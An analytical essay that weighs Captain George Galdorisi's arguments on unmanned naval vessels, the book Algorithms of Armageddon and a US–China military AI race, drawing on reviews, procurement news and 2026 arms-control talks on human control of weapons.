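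The plan helps explain what USVs are for, but it does much less to show that they are reliable, because the mission lasts under two days on his own schedule. The Defiant, a 180-foot experimental ship with no accommodation for a crew, is a better test of reliability. It has changed its own oil five times and refueled at sea, but Fitzpatrick reports that its 2,300 miles of unmanned travel amount to only eight or ten days. Mark Rice, who manages the program, called longer voyages "unfinished business".

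Galdorisi knows the danger of deploying unmanned systems too early. *Paving the Way for Maritime Autonomous Systems* (Laird, 2021) quotes him from an interview that year as saying that DASH, the Navy's unmanned anti-submarine helicopter of the 1960s, "failed spectacularly because the technology wasn't robust enough". By 2021, Congress also had reason to remember such failures. It has since provided much more money, with roughly $2.1 billion for medium USVs and $1.5 billion for small ones, according to Ocean News' *The US Navy Breaks New Ground with USV Autonomy*.

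In *AI at War*, Paul Scharre offers a different explanation for slow progress, arguing that the culture of naval aviators held back unmanned strike aircraft. The Navy landed an experimental unmanned jet on a carrier in 2013, but later changed its plan for an armed surveillance aircraft into a plan for a tanker. Galdorisi, a naval aviator who co-edited the book, seems not to have responded to Scharre's criticism, and his own accounts of the delays focus on immature technology, cost and Congress. The criticism may also matter less for USVs, which don't take pilots' jobs, though they could still compete with crewed ships for money.

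### What the Navy bought in 2026

On September 29, 2026, the Navy announced that it was buying 30 medium USVs. Ceder (2026), in *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs*, reports that Saronic, Huntington Ingalls Industries and Galliano Marine Services will each build ten, at an average of $40 million per vessel. The Navy expects the first before the end of September 2027. The order costs about $1.2 billion, a little more than half the price of one destroyer, which supports Galdorisi's argument that USVs are a cheap way to add hulls. However, they can't replace a destroyer's capabilities, and 30 is far fewer than 150.

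The vessels he singled out did badly in the competition. In Defense.info's *The U.S. Navy and the New "Hybrid Fleet"* (2025), he named the Sea Hunter, Textron's boat and Martac's Devil Rays as the three USVs furthest along in development. Leidos, which built the Sea Hunter, competed for the order and lost, and neither Textron nor Martac was among the seven companies that completed the sea trials. The Devil Ray can't be judged by this result, because he was using "medium" very loosely. The medium vessels that Fitzpatrick describes are 150 to 180 feet long, while the smaller Devil Ray is 24 feet, the same length as the Corsair, which she counts as small. The Navy has also bought small boats, but its $392 million contract in late 2025 was for Corsairs.

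The Navy tested the vessels at sea before ordering them, as Congress had wanted and much as Galdorisi recommends. But its leaders had been asking for unmanned ships since at least 2022, so his articles aren't needed to explain the decision. A month later, Seck (2026), in *US Navy wants more visible role for drone boats*, reported that one was deploying for the first time. Earlier prototypes had joined RIMPAC, a large international exercise, but the Navy should learn more from a deployment about how long these vessels last in ordinary service.

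The Pentagon is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to unify its drone efforts. DefenseScoop reported in December 2026 that an internal memo calls for the command to start work by October 1, 2027. Robert Work had argued for such a central authority at the conference that led to *AI at War*. Galdorisi's April article describes Caudle's smaller plan for a commander of robotic systems, who would supply a strike group with unmanned craft and know how to control them.

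## Why does he think the United States could lose a military AI race?

Galdorisi thinks China and Russia want military AI more than the United States does and face fewer obstacles to getting it. He has good evidence of what those governments intend, but much less of what their forces can do. He and Tangredi make the argument in full in their 2024 book *Algorithms of Armageddon*, though Galdorisi had been making it for years. While moderating a panel at WEST, a naval conference in San Diego, in March 2020, he told the audience that America's rivals were "galloping ahead" with AI investments while "Big Navy" was still working out how to organize itself, according to AFCEA's *Is the Navy Missing the Boat with AI?*.

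The other speakers mostly described problems the Navy would have even without a rival. Connor McLemore, who flew a radar plane in the Iraq war in 2003, remembered aircraft returning to the carrier still carrying their bombs, although there were plenty of targets. The targeting staff on the ground couldn't keep up, and the crews had only paper and grease pencils to sort out the problem. Tangredi asked how the Navy would know whether an enemy had tampered with its AI.

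Galdorisi's remedies were modest too. In The Convergence's *Algorithms of Armageddon with CAPT (Ret.) George Galdorisi* (2021), an interview for a US Army podcast, he described himself and his colleagues as "techno-realists". He wanted the services to start with "low hanging fruit" such as self-driving supply trucks, because soldiers had died on fuel and water convoys in Iraq and Afghanistan. Those deaths are a good reason to automate trucks whether or not China has AI, and the race is his reason for doing it quickly.

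### What China and Russia have announced

In the 2021 paper, Galdorisi and Tangredi rely heavily on public statements. President Putin said in 2017 that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world". That year, a plan from China's State Council called for AI to move between civilian and military use, and for the armed forces to apply it to command decisions, war-gaming and equipment. Galdorisi and Tangredi call the competition "essentially an arms race".

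Putin's remark was a prediction and committed Russia to nothing. The Chinese plan is more specific, but much of its content is close to what Galdorisi wants for the US Navy. Russian strategists have a similar emphasis. According to a Center for Naval Analyses report quoted in the paper, they care especially about managing information for decisions.

The authors worry even more that America's rivals, because they are authoritarian, may be less committed to keeping a human in the loop. They think this is especially true of Russia, but cite only a *Forbes* column by the roboticist Noel Sharkey and a post on a US Army blog, which isn't much support for such an important claim. Authoritarian rule could also either weaken or strengthen human control, since a ruler who distrusts his officers might prefer software to them, or might refuse to let anything fire without his permission.

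### The book and its central claim

*Algorithms of Armageddon* starts by defining big data, machine learning and AI, then covers how Russia and China use them. According to its publisher, the Naval Institute Press, the central chapters cover AI in weapons, human-machine teams, arms races and the laws of war. The later chapters are about whether AI could lead to a world war.

In *Preparing Today for Tomorrow's AI Wars*, a review for The Cipher Brief, Glenn Gerstell recounts how that war might begin. AI launches a massive Chinese missile attack on American naval forces in the Pacific. The attack succeeds in some versions and fails against defensive AI in others. Gerstell, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, found the scenarios disturbingly realistic. They illustrate why a fleet might need automated defenses, but the authors decide how good each side's AI is, so the outcomes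 aren't evidence of who is ahead.

Syed Ahmed Ali, a researcher at the Centre for Aerospace and Security Studies in Islamabad, says the book also leaves out nuclear deterrence. The omission is serious because the story is about a massive Chinese attack on the US fleet, and each government would have to consider whether the other might use nuclear weapons.

Despite the title, the authors mainly fear what people will do with AI, not that machines will take over. In the blog post *Book Shelf 24-19 ~ OODDA, Flux, and the Algorithms of Armageddon*, the wargamer Rocky Mountain Navy quotes Robert Work, who wrote the foreword, agreeing that the true danger is "humans using AI to control other humans". Work added that he didn't share all of the authors' conclusions.

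The book's example is social credit in China. As Chris O'Flaherty summarized it in *The Naval Review* in March 2025, the Communist Party uses surveillance data to score citizens instantly, and the scores determine whether they may shop, travel or attend sporting events. An occupying army could do the same by issuing a phone to everyone in a defeated population.

That account of social credit is exaggerated. China has blacklists, which keep people who defy court judgments off planes and fast trains, and various local schemes, but it has no single national score for every citizen. The police system in Xinjiang is a much better example, because it combines data from checkpoints, cameras and phones to pick out people for investigation, many of them Uyghurs. An occupier could copy parts of it, but would also need police to enforce it and a way to deal with people who left their phones at home.

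The distinction between people and machines is less sharp than the slogan suggests, because a government that uses AI to dominate another country could lose control of its own weapons while doing so. The publisher notes that the later chapters also raise the possibility of humans failing to control military AI.

### Whether people can stay in control

The authors hope that combining human judgment with machine speed will keep people in control. O'Flaherty describes their evidence from chess. After IBM's Deep Blue computer beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, people working with chess programs later beat powerful computers playing alone. But chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds very little. War is much less orderly than chess, so people may remain useful there for longer, but the example now suggests that the advantage of teaming people with machines can be temporary.

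The book's most original idea about control is doubt, a step Galdorisi and Tangredi add for humans between deciding and acting in Boyd's loop. They argue that AI has worked with complete information and fixed rules, and ask what a chess machine would do if its opponent suddenly produced a checkerboard. They wrote that nobody had built a system that could adapt.

This was already partly wrong in 2024. AI had beaten professionals at poker, in which players hide their cards, as the authors' anthology had noted. Today's general-purpose models can also play checkers and follow rules they have just been given. The concern about doubt has held up better, since a model can still give wrong answers with high confidence, and an enemy can feed it false data. These risks are also a reason to be careful about a race, because the side that fields AI first could be the first to be misled by it.

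### Why China and Russia might get ahead

Catherine Batch explains the race argument in full in her review of the book for the Australian Army Research Centre. China's government can make private companies share their technology. Russia has fewer people of fighting age and hopes that AI will make up for them. The United States keeps commercial and military work further apart, and its procurement rules shut out small companies that can't afford to comply with them.

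According to Batch, the authors say that China has forced companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance, TikTok's owner, to hand over algorithms. They may mean a 2022 rule requiring companies to register their recommendation algorithms with the internet regulator. If so, the example is weak, because knowing how an app ranks videos doesn't help an army much. The broader point is reasonable, since a Chinese company would find it very hard to refuse the state. But forcing companies to cooperate doesn't guarantee that the armed forces will choose good products or learn to use them.

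Galdorisi told The Coronado Times that Russia was "very methodically using AI to substitute for soldiers". The war in Ukraine only partly supports this. Russia has used enormous numbers of drones there, some with software that helps them home in on a target. But it has also kept sending infantry forward despite very heavy casualties, and although it may want to replace soldiers with AI, so far it has mostly recruited more of them.

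His complaint about American procurement is easier to accept, though it has become less true. Saronic, founded in 2022, already has Navy contracts. But it had a lot of private money, so its success doesn't show that a company with twenty employees and a good algorithm could do the same.

### The five closing points and the problem of a treaty

The authors end with five points, which Gerstell quotes. In short, they are:

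- AI helps tyrants rule.
- The world won't reach a consensus on AI.
- Arms control treaties can't effectively constrain it.
- Silicon Valley is somewhat ambivalent about defense, and so about national security.
- The United States will lose the military AI race unless it makes a direct and significant effort.

Xinjiang supports the first point. The next two are odd, because Gerstell also reports that the authors would prefer a global treaty that limits the first use of AI weapons and requires human control over lethal ones. They could want a treaty without expecting to get one, but the third point implies that a treaty would fail even if countries signed it. Gerstell quotes the five points but paraphrases the treaty preference, so the points are probably the better guide to what the authors expect. Batch also found a call for a global conversation about rules, so the authors don't seem to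 have given up on diplomacy.

The best argument for their pessimism is that such a treaty would be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but a software update can take the human out of the loop on a drone from one day to the next. Governments did ban blinding laser weapons in 1995, before any army had deployed them widely, and the ban has largely held. But those lasers were easier to give up than autonomous weapons, which are already useful.

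In November 2026 the 128 countries in the UN convention on conventional weapons agreed to spend two years on the "elaboration" of an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (New Indian Express, 2026) reports that some governments objected to the word "negotiate". Most countries wanted a binding agreement, but the United States and Russia were reluctant, and every decision required consensus. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the result "watered-down". The authors were wrong if they meant that governments would never agree to begin, but governments still do not agree on what the rules should be.

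China and the United States have made more progress on narrower questions. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to keep nuclear weapons under human control, which *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* cites as a sign that even rivals share an interest in avoiding accidental war. In September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) adds that their militaries also planned a memorandum on crisis communications.

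Two months later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". A single drone strike might not count as "major", and a human can be "involved" without approving each target. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

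These statements don't constrain anyone yet, but they complicate the assumption that Americans care more about human control. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reports that Xi urged safeguards at the September summit while Trump resisted curbs. Xi's words alone don't show whether he meant it or wanted to slow down a competitor.

An agreement would probably matter most for nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* proposes that military officials report regularly on the AI tools they use in nuclear operations, with independent audits. This would at least give each side something to check, though either military seems unlikely to welcome the audits.

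### Silicon Valley and Project Maven

The charge against Silicon Valley goes back to Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone video. According to Lawfare, a colleague of Drew Cukor, the program's founder, paid a startup $120,000 to train a model that could put a white dot on a chosen kind of object. Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work was impressed and approved the program in April 2017, and Cukor's team enlisted Google and Microsoft. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested, and the company decided not to renew its contract.

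Galdorisi and Tangredi wrote in 2021 that Google's departure was especially worrying because Maven "has nothing to do with armed unmanned systems". That description was too reassuring, because although the software didn't fire anything, finding objects in drone video is an early step toward attacking them. In February 2024, weeks before the book came out, an American official confirmed that Maven's algorithms had helped identify targets for air strikes in the Middle East. The employees understood where the work could lead, whether or not they were right to oppose it.

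Gerstell found the charge of ambivalence "a bit dated or at least exaggerated". He noted that investors were eagerly backing defense startups and that large technology companies had become less reluctant, especially after Russia invaded Ukraine. His objection has grown stronger since, because in 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons, and the Pentagon gave Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

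The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over fully autonomous weapons shows that companies and the Pentagon still disagree about limits on military AI. But Anthropic was already working for the military. The Pentagon may reasonably object to a supplier setting its policy, but on this question Anthropic's position was closer to that of Galdorisi, who wants an operator in the loop. A company's ambivalence about one use of AI is therefore poor evidence that it is ambivalent about national security.

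### Is the United States losing?

The authors make two different claims about the race. O'Flaherty quotes them as saying that the United States "is losing" it, while their fifth closing point is that the country will lose without a significant effort. The second claim is very hard to disprove, because if the United States stays ahead, they can say it made the effort.

The first claim doesn't fit the evidence on AI models, since American labs still make the strongest ones. Bessent said in November 2026 that China was "probably many years behind" in chips, but he was guessing, and he was defending the administration's export controls at the time.

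Galdorisi could still be right about military adoption, which is a separate question. The US Navy's order for medium unmanned vessels, for example, came only in September 2026. If simple algorithms are enough for many jobs, as he believes, China doesn't need the best models for those jobs and only has to put adequate software into service faster. Outsiders can't easily tell whether it has. China hasn't fought a major war since 1979, so there is little evidence of how its new systems, or the people using them, would perform in combat. Sources from Chinese and Russian officials or officers might at least show what the two militaries find difficult, but Ali complains that the book uses few of them.

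Counting allies would also change the comparison between the United States and China. Ana P., a CIA analyst who reviewed the book in the agency's journal, *Studies in Intelligence*, in March 2026, thought it covered too many topics and that some chapters were "chaotic and disjointed". She wanted more about allies and about how the military could work with private industry. The limited coverage of allies weakens the race argument in particular, because a Dutch company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips and a Taiwanese company makes most of those chips. China has to compete with these allies as well as the United States, which doesn't have to do everything itself.

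Reviewers in the American military have generally accepted the argument. Kevin Boyce of the US Army War College agreed in September 2025 that America must master "the algorithms of war to remain dominant". But according to Batch, the authors caution that people often exaggerate what AI can do and that it won't decide a war by itself. If so, a country could fall behind in military AI and still win with better submarines, more missiles or more allies.

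Some scholars reject the idea of an arms race. An essay in Peace Policy, a University of Notre Dame publication, argues that a narrow focus on winning one leaves too little room for cooperation. Paul Scharre argued in a 2021 article, "Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory", that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile, and that military spending on it was too small to count as an arms race in the usual sense. But he praised the 2024 book as "a call to arms", so he evidently agrees that the military should adopt AI.

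Scharre worried mainly that fear of falling behind would lead militaries to cut corners on testing. Galdorisi knows this danger from the failure of DASH, the Navy's early unmanned helicopter. He also wants AI weapons to "first do no harm", and it takes time to establish that they meet that standard. The more convincing he makes the race sound, the harder it becomes for a program manager to ask for that time.
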